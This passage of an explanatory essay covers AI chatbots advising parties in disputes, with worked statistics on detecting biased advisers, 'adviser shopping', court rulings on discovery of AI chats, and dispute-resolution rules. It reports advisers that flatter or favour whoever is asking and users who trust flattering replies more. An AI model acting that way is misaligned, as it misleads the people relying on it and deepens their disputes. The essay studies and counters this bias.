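Partisan advice can still bring people closer to agreement, because they start with biased views of their own. Its effect should be judged against what they would have believed without it. Suppose Ana thinks that $80,000 is fair for her, while Ben thinks she should get $60,000. They consult an adviser with a role gap of $6,000, which recommends $73,000 for her when she asks and $67,000 for her when he asks. If each adopts the recommendation, they end up $6,000 apart instead of $20,000, even though the adviser favoured whoever was asking.

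A biased adviser can still help the parties agree if its bias is smaller than theirs. It does harm if its role gap is larger than their original disagreement, or if they accept only the answers that suit them.

An adviser might help more by pointing out the weaknesses in each side's case. Babcock and colleagues tested a version of this without an adviser. They gave 49 pairs of business students the motorcycle case and 30 minutes to settle it, and charged each side $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. In 23 of the pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

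| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Gap between predictions of the judge's award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The effect is very large for such an easy exercise, but the experiment was small. Only 10 pairs failed to settle, 9 of them without the list. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to compromise. Stark and Milyavsky add that the instructions described the bias and warned that it led to failed negotiations, so the list may not explain the whole effect. Still, a warning alone had made no difference in earlier research. People who heard about the bias expected it in their opponents and seemed to think they were immune.

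When Stark and Milyavsky asked half of their law students to list the weaknesses in their client's case, the gap between the two sides' predictions of the award disappeared, but the gap between their views of a fair settlement barely moved, from $16,351 to $15,684. Listing weaknesses may therefore help Ana and Ben if they are heading for an arbitrator and need a realistic forecast. It may do little if Ana believes that capital should count for more than hours. Stark and Milyavsky suggest asking people to describe the dispute from the other side's point of view instead, but they did not test this.

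The exercise may also be less effective when people have more at stake. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of practising lawyers that found no such benefit in real cases. Its researchers suspected that lawyers resist the correction more when they are invested in the outcome.

A language model could at least point out weaknesses in a party's case that the party would not think of. In the 2026 experiments, people who received critical replies were less sure of themselves and more willing to make amends than people who received flattering ones, which gives some reason for optimism. Stanford reports that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. Ana could go further and ask for the best argument that Ben deserves $60,000, and for the facts about her own contribution that a neutral person would question.

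But Ana would have to want the answer. In the motorcycle experiments, the researchers decided who would list weaknesses and participants could not ask for an easier exercise, whereas Ana can close the conversation and open another. The people who most need correction may be the least likely to ask for it, especially since users trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to return to it.

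## How steering and shopping could be detected or ruled out

Ben can't see how many conversations Ana closed before she found the one she shows him. But he can test her adviser, check whether the answer she submitted is typical for that adviser, or ask for her records. They can also agree in advance on rules that leave little opportunity for steering or shopping.

### The swap test as an audit

The swap test shows whether an adviser favours whoever is asking. Anyone can run one.

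1. Write one account of the dispute with every fact that a reasonable fairness standard might use.
2. Make two versions that differ only in who is asking. Ana's says "I put in $60,000 and my partner put in $20,000", and Ben's says "My partner put in $60,000 and I put in $20,000".
3. Put each version to the adviser many times, in a new conversation each time, with memory off and the same settings.
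4. Convert every answer to Ana's share, so that telling Ben to take $50,000 counts as $70,000.
5. Subtract the average for Ben's version from the average for Ana's. This is the role gap, which the tester then compares with the noise floor.

Suppose Ben asks 20 times from each side. Ana's version gives her $72,000 on average and his gives her $56,000, and the answers to each version have a standard deviation of $8,000. The role gap is $16,000. Even if the adviser had no role gap, the two averages would differ a little by chance, typically by about one standard error:

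standard error = $8,000 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ $2,530

The $16,000 gap is 6.3 times its standard error of $2,530, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The true gap probably lies between $10,900 and $21,100.

If Ben had asked only once from each side and seen the same $16,000 difference, he could have concluded very little, because an adviser with no role gap would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Twenty runs from each side are usually enough to detect a gap of $7,000, but detecting a gap of $2,000 as reliably takes about 250 per side. With enough runs, even a $100 gap would be detectable, so testers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter to them.

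A few more versions of the question make the test more informative.

| Change to the question | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Retell the dispute in the third person | Which party's version departs from a neutral one |
| Paraphrase both versions in ten ways | Whether the role gap depends on one wording |
| Mention a van that cost $55,000 or $85,000 | Whether irrelevant numbers move the share |
| Raise Ben's no-deal payoff to $45,000 | Whether the adviser responds to relevant facts |

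If Ana gets $64,000 on average in the third-person version, the adviser favours each partner by $8,000 when that partner asks. If she gets $71,000, the adviser favours Ana by only $1,000 but Ben by $15,000. The third-person average is only a reference, since retelling a quarrel in the third person can itself change a model's verdict.

Twenty runs of one wording are evidence about that wording only. A tester with ten paraphrases should calculate a role gap for each and treat the results as ten observations. Suppose these gaps average $3,000 with a standard deviation of $9,000. The standard error is about $2,850, so there is little evidence of a consistent lean. One of the ten wordings could still have a gap of $16,000, which Ana could exploit if she found that wording.

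The last row of the table matters because an adviser that always recommended equal shares would pass the other tests. Testers should also use the same app as the parties, because the quarrel tests gave different results in apps than through the API.

### Rerunning a submitted opinion

An adviser with no role gap can still give Ana a lucky answer. Suppose she submits an opinion that she should get $81,400, along with the prompt that produced it. Ben gives the adviser the same prompt 500 times, and only ten answers are higher than hers, which puts hers at about the 98th percentile.

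A single honest answer is equally likely to land at any percentile. For the best of *n* answers to land at percentile *u*, written as a fraction, one of them must land there and the other *n* − 1 must all be lower, each with probability *u*. The best of *n* answers is therefore more likely than a single answer to land there by a factor of

*n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹

For the best of 20 answers at the 98th percentile, the factor is 20 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 13.6. A factor below 1 means the answer is more likely to be a single draw.

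| Percentile of the submitted answer | Factor for best of 5 | Factor for best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.31 | 0.00004 |
| 80th | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| 90th | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 98th | 4.6 | 13.6 |

A factor of 13.6 can still leave Ana more likely to be honest than not. If one party in 20 collects 20 answers and the rest ask once, the factor raises the chance that she shopped from 5% to about 42%. Among 10,000 people who each ask once, about 200 will get an answer in the top 2%, and it would be unjust to accuse them all. Ben also needs many reruns. If he made only 50 and saw one higher answer, the true percentile of Ana's answer could be as low as the 89th, where the factor is about 2.

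Many cases from one party are much stronger evidence than a single case. An insurer might submit AI opinions in hundreds of disputes. If ten of them each fell at the 90th percentile, none would look remarkable alone, but multiplying their ten factors of 2.7 gives about 20,000. Such a result would need checking for innocent causes that affect every case. For example, the provider may have updated the model since the insurer used it, which could shift all ten percentiles in the same direction.

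Ben also has to reproduce the conditions under which Ana asked. *Uncharted Waters* (Zolner and Farrior, 2025) describes a copyright case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a magistrate judge reasoned that nobody could replicate tests of ChatGPT without the exact prompts and account settings. If Ana's app had stored months of complaints about Ben, he could not reproduce those conditions from her prompt alone.

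A shopper can evade the test by submitting a less extreme answer. If the adviser's answers average $65,000 with a standard deviation of $8,000, the 85th percentile is about $73,300. Ana could collect 20 answers and submit one near that figure. The factor would be close to 1, even though her answer would be more than $8,000 above the average.

The test also misses most shopping over wordings. In the earlier invented example, answers to the same wording had a standard deviation of $3,000, and rewording added variation with a standard deviation of $5,000. If Ana tries 20 wordings once each, her best answer exceeds the average by about $10,900, of which about $8,000 comes from the wording and $2,900 from luck. When Ben reruns her prompt, his answers include the same wording effect, so he can detect only the luck. Her answer will typically fall near the 83rd percentile of his reruns, which is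 unremarkable.

Reruns can't reveal omitted facts either. The $84,000 that Ana got by not saying how many hours Ben worked would look exactly typical.

Ben can learn more by changing the prompt. Among neutral paraphrases, the best of Ana's 20 wordings would fall at about the 97th percentile. If he adds his hours to the other prompt, which left them out, the recommendation falls from $84,000 to $70,000, so the omission was worth $14,000. He could not tell from either result whether Ana had acted deliberately.

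### Keeping a record of every query

Ana could promise to disclose every query she makes about the dispute, including those with unwelcome answers. Ben would then not have to guess how many answers she had discarded.

Full disclosure, however, may show Ben that Ana would settle for $62,000, or give him a list of weaknesses in her case. If she expects him to read everything, she may stop asking the questions that would make her more realistic. A narrower promise could cover only requests for a neutral estimate, and someone both partners trust could read her other conversations to check that she had kept it.

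Chatbot companies hold records that could help with checking. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, and that in January 2026 a federal court upheld orders to produce 20 million of them in copyright litigation. Those logs were a de-identified sample, so they would not help anyone count one person's queries. With Ana's consent, a provider could count the queries on her account, but not those on any account she did not disclose.

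A provider could also add a digital signature to a transcript, a code that only the provider can create but anyone can check. This would show which model answered and that Ana hadn't edited the conversation. It wouldn't rule out other conversations unless the signed transcript included a running count of her queries.

Ana could also commit to a query before running it. She would send Ben the exact prompt and the adviser's name, then run the query once with him watching. If she wanted to keep the prompt private until then, she could first send a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if she changed the text.

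Committing to a wording takes away the benefit of a lucky answer, because she can't know how the official run will turn out. But she can still test wordings before she commits. If she tried 20 wordings once each and committed to the most successful, she would lose the $2,900 that came from luck and keep, on average, the $8,000 that came from the wording.

She could also rehearse on a model that runs entirely on her own computer, which leaves no record with any provider. Keeping only the files on her computer would not have the same effect. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, gave a desktop program linked to his ChatGPT account access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he hadn't uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive. On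 2 December 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to an AI tool. Tillman had broken a court order by doing this without first certifying the safeguards it required.

### When a court will open the chats

If a dispute reaches court, a judge may be able to order a party to hand over AI conversations, though American courts disagreed about this in 2026.

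In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled on about 31 documents that recorded exchanges between Claude and Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant. FBI agents had seized the documents under a search warrant. Heppner had used Claude to outline possible defences, which his lawyers had not suggested he do. The judge held that neither of the two protections Heppner claimed applied.

- Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and its privacy policy allowed the provider to disclose conversations to third parties. Heppner had also consulted it on his own initiative. Sharing the documents with his lawyers later did not make them privileged.
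- The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that its purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents, which did not reflect their strategy at the time.

The judge left open whether privilege might apply if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. The judge also did not decide what one party to a civil dispute can demand from another, because the government had seized the documents instead of requesting them from Heppner before trial.

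*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes four 2026 civil rulings that protected most of the AI material at issue.

| Case | Who used the AI tool | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Michigan, 10 February) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | The plaintiff could withhold the AI materials |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado, 30 March) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work-product protection applied, but he had to name any tool he had used with confidential information |
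| *Tate v. Legacy* (Texas, 3 June) | The non-lawyer head of a company that had lawyers | The company could withhold nearly all the chats, but had to list the discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York, 4 June) | A defendant without a lawyer | The judge cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for his whole account |

Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that a magistrate judge in Michigan reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one does not give up the protection. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and he had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* reports that the judge in Texas read the chats privately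 before deciding. Ana and Ben could use that arrangement for their own disclosure promise.

These rulings may not settle much. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) describes them as narrow, dependent on their facts and mostly from trial courts. They also concern material prepared for litigation, whereas Ana might consult a chatbot when neither partner expects a lawsuit. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) suggests that such ordinary business use is unlikely to be protected. Marchand and Lawrence (2026) report in *AI Legal Watch* that in a Delaware dispute over a payment that followed a company's sale, the court found the chatbot exchanges of the buyer's chief executive especially persuasive.

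*Tremblay v. OpenAI* came closest to adviser shopping. A group of authors accused OpenAI of training its models on their books. Their lawyers attached ChatGPT's summaries of the books to the complaint as evidence but withheld test results that did not support the claim. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI protested that the court had seen only "preferred, cherry-picked results".

The magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce everything, but the district judge overruled that order in August 2024 because the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT and OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for them. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes the judge calling such material "virtually undiscoverable". The authors had already agreed to hand over the prompts behind the summaries they used.

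If other courts follow this approach, Ben could get the prompt behind an opinion that Ana submits, but not the queries her lawyer discarded. He could rerun the prompt and calculate a percentile, but he couldn't count her attempts. She would also have a reason to let her lawyer do the shopping, because federal rules give a lawyer's thinking stronger protection than a party's own.

Expert witnesses face different rules, and judges have disagreed about them too. In a pollution case against Shell, an expert's team used GPT-4o to choose which documents she would read. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) reprints a magistrate judge's order to disclose the prompts because choosing the documents was part of the expert's method. A district judge upheld the order in November 2026, but Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became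 Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts.

A Nevada judge reached a different result for an expert who had used ChatGPT to research and draft a report. According to National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book*, the expert had to disclose ChatGPT's summaries of earlier cases but could withhold the prompts. The other side could therefore check the summaries for invented citations but could not see how the expert had asked for the summaries.

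The Connecticut order also required the party that hired the Shell expert to sign a statement if a diligent search found nothing more, and the party could be penalized if the statement proved untrue. Ana and Ben could adopt a similar rule, but a penalty deters little if detection is unlikely. Suppose Ana would gain $11,600 by shopping, and Ben would have a one-in-ten chance of catching her. To make shopping unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed $116,000, almost all the money they have to divide.

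### Rules to agree before anyone asks

Because detection is so unreliable, Ana and Ben would do better to agree in advance on how they will get advice. This could simply shift the dispute to which adviser to use or which facts to present, with each partner pushing for whatever favours them. How far it does so depends on the rule they choose.

#### A joint statement of facts

Ana and Ben could write one account together and give it to every adviser. Each would have a strong reason to catch the other's omissions. Ben, for instance, would insist on including the hours.

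The partners can decide what to include by the same rule as in the swap test. If they disagree about a fact, the adviser can give an answer for each version. Suppose Ana says that Ben worked 1,000 hours and he says 1,500. If the adviser again counts an hour of work as $20, she gets $76,400 on her version and $70,000 on his. The partners then know that the disputed hours change her share by $6,400, and they can look for old calendars or split the difference.

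A joint statement is less effective at preventing steering through emphasis. Each partner could add pages of true but minor details, and the order of the two partners' sections might affect the advice. A word limit for each partner would help, as would submitting the statement in both orders.

#### An adviser named in advance

Partners could name an adviser in the agreement that sets up their venture, before they know exactly what they will quarrel about. That makes it harder to choose an adviser for its answer. But if Ana already knows that she will supply most of the capital, she could propose a model whose advice tends to favor investors. Ben could then test the model and refuse it, which he can't do if she secretly picks an adviser after the quarrel starts.

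A named model may no longer exist when the partners need it. If the agreement specifies "the latest version", neither partner can choose the adviser for a known bias, though they cannot test it in advance. The agreement should also fix the prompt and settings, or the partners will compete over those instead.

#### Queries from both sides

Another rule is to ask once on behalf of each partner and average the answers. In the swap test above, the mean answers were $72,000 and $56,000, so Ana would get $64,000. This removes the bias only if the adviser favours each partner by the same amount when asked on that partner's behalf. If the neutral figure is $71,000, averaging costs Ana $7,000.

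If each partner writes a separate account, the average also favors whoever is better at steering. Giving both accounts to the adviser in one prompt is safer, because Ben's account can supply the hours that Ana left out. The better-written account may still sway the adviser, so this rule works best alongside a joint statement.

#### The median of a fixed panel

Ana and Ben could put the same question to five named advisers and take the median answer. Once they have fixed the panel and the prompt, neither can shop for a better answer, because nobody can discard one.

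The median also limits the damage from one badly chosen adviser. Suppose four neutral advisers give independent answers that average $65,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and Ana adds a fifth adviser that always awards her all $120,000. On average, the mean rises by $11,000, but the median rises by only about $3,000. If two of the five advisers always award her everything, the median rises by about $8,500, and with three she controls the result.

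Ana and Ben therefore each have a reason to try to influence which advisers are on the panel. If Ana picks two that favour investors and Ben picks two that favour workers, the fifth may decide the outcome, so they could draw it at random from a list that both accept. Even then, a panel does not protect against a bias that all the advisers share.

### A figure that neither side has seen

Another way to keep either party from shopping is for the mediator to consult the chatbot. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a dispute over the wrongful termination of a lease. The landlord wanted $550,000 from the tenant's guarantor, who refused to pay more than $120,000. When the talks stalled, the mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it recommended $275,000.

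Sankary thought ChatGPT's figure was more than the tenant's side would pay, so he kept it to himself. He asked the lawyers whether their clients would accept the figure unseen if they could not agree on one themselves. Both sides said yes and went back to bargaining. The tenant's side eventually offered $270,000 and the landlord accepted. They asked for ChatGPT's figure only after signing, and both were still satisfied when they heard it.

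The Program on Negotiation attributes the settlement to the parties' wish to avoid leaving the decision to ChatGPT. That is plausible, but they might have settled anyway. The settlement's closeness to ChatGPT's figure is also weak evidence that the figure was fair, because Sankary knew it during the later talks and could have nudged the parties towards it without meaning to.

Agreeing to be bound by a sealed figure if talks fail can help even if both sides are overconfident. Suppose Ana and Ben make this agreement and each expects a favourable figure. They may stop bargaining and open the envelope, and one of them will be disappointed. But they will still divide the $120,000, whereas without a binding fallback they might lose the $40,000 surplus. The sealed figure must leave both of them better off than no deal, or one may try to back out.

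The mediator could pick a favourable answer, although neither partner can. A mediator who liked Ben might ask ten times and seal the lowest figure for Ana. Both partners should therefore approve the facts and the question. The mediator should run the query once, or take the median of a fixed number of runs, and keep the full transcript for the partners to inspect afterwards.

Predicting what people will settle for is also different from finding a fair division. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* reports a test by the developer of Claudius ADR, an experimental service. The developer gave a model the documents from twelve anonymised disputes, and the model's suggested settlement was within 10% of the real one in every case.

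This happened only after the developer had carefully refined the prompts. If the same twelve disputes guided that refinement, the results are much weaker evidence of how the service would do on a new dispute. If Ben had settled for little because he urgently needed money, a model could predict his settlement perfectly and still recommend an unfair one.

### How AI arbitration takes in each side's facts

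Some parties can now choose an arbitration service that combines several of these rules. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure.

1. Both parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. They check whether the AI has summarised their submissions accurately.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
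4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

Both parties must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitration service. It began with construction disputes and, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, is now also available for commercial disputes that involve two parties and rest on documents alone. The association advertises that the service cuts costs by 35–45% and resolves disputes 20–25% faster.

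The law firm Dechert explains that the system takes in each side's position statement, exhibits and legal authorities. If Ana leaves out Ben's hours, he can submit his timesheets. The summaries let both of them object before the AI drafts an award, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says this may reassure parties, who often feel that a judge has misunderstood them.

Checking a summary is weaker than agreeing on the facts, because Ben can confirm that the AI correctly reported Ana's claim that he worked 1,000 hours even if he knows the claim is false. He and Ana may also use the feedback stage to argue their cases again, and some models are easier to persuade when an argument comes as an objection to their first answer. The service excludes cases that depend on the credibility of witnesses, so it would not suit Ana and Ben if they had no timesheets and had to rely on memory.

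The human arbitrator can correct mistakes in the draft, but the AI's proposed figure may still anchor the award. A study could test this by having some arbitrators write down their own figure before they see the draft, then comparing their awards with those of arbitrators who saw the draft first.

Because both parties must opt in, Ana cannot impose an adviser on Ben, but each has a reason to study the adviser before agreeing. The association has also introduced a Resolution Simulator, which Dechert says uses the same AI reasoning to produce simulated decisions. BriefGlance's *AAA's AI Arbitration Platform Wins Awards, Signals Shift in Dispute Resolution* describes it as a tool for one party to use alone.

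A simulation could give Ana a realistic forecast and make her more willing to settle. It could also let her test different versions of her case and submit the most successful one to the real arbitrator. Ben's evidence would limit what she could gain by leaving out facts, but not by improving her wording. The association could reduce the advantage from wording by giving both parties the same number of simulations and telling each how many the other had used.
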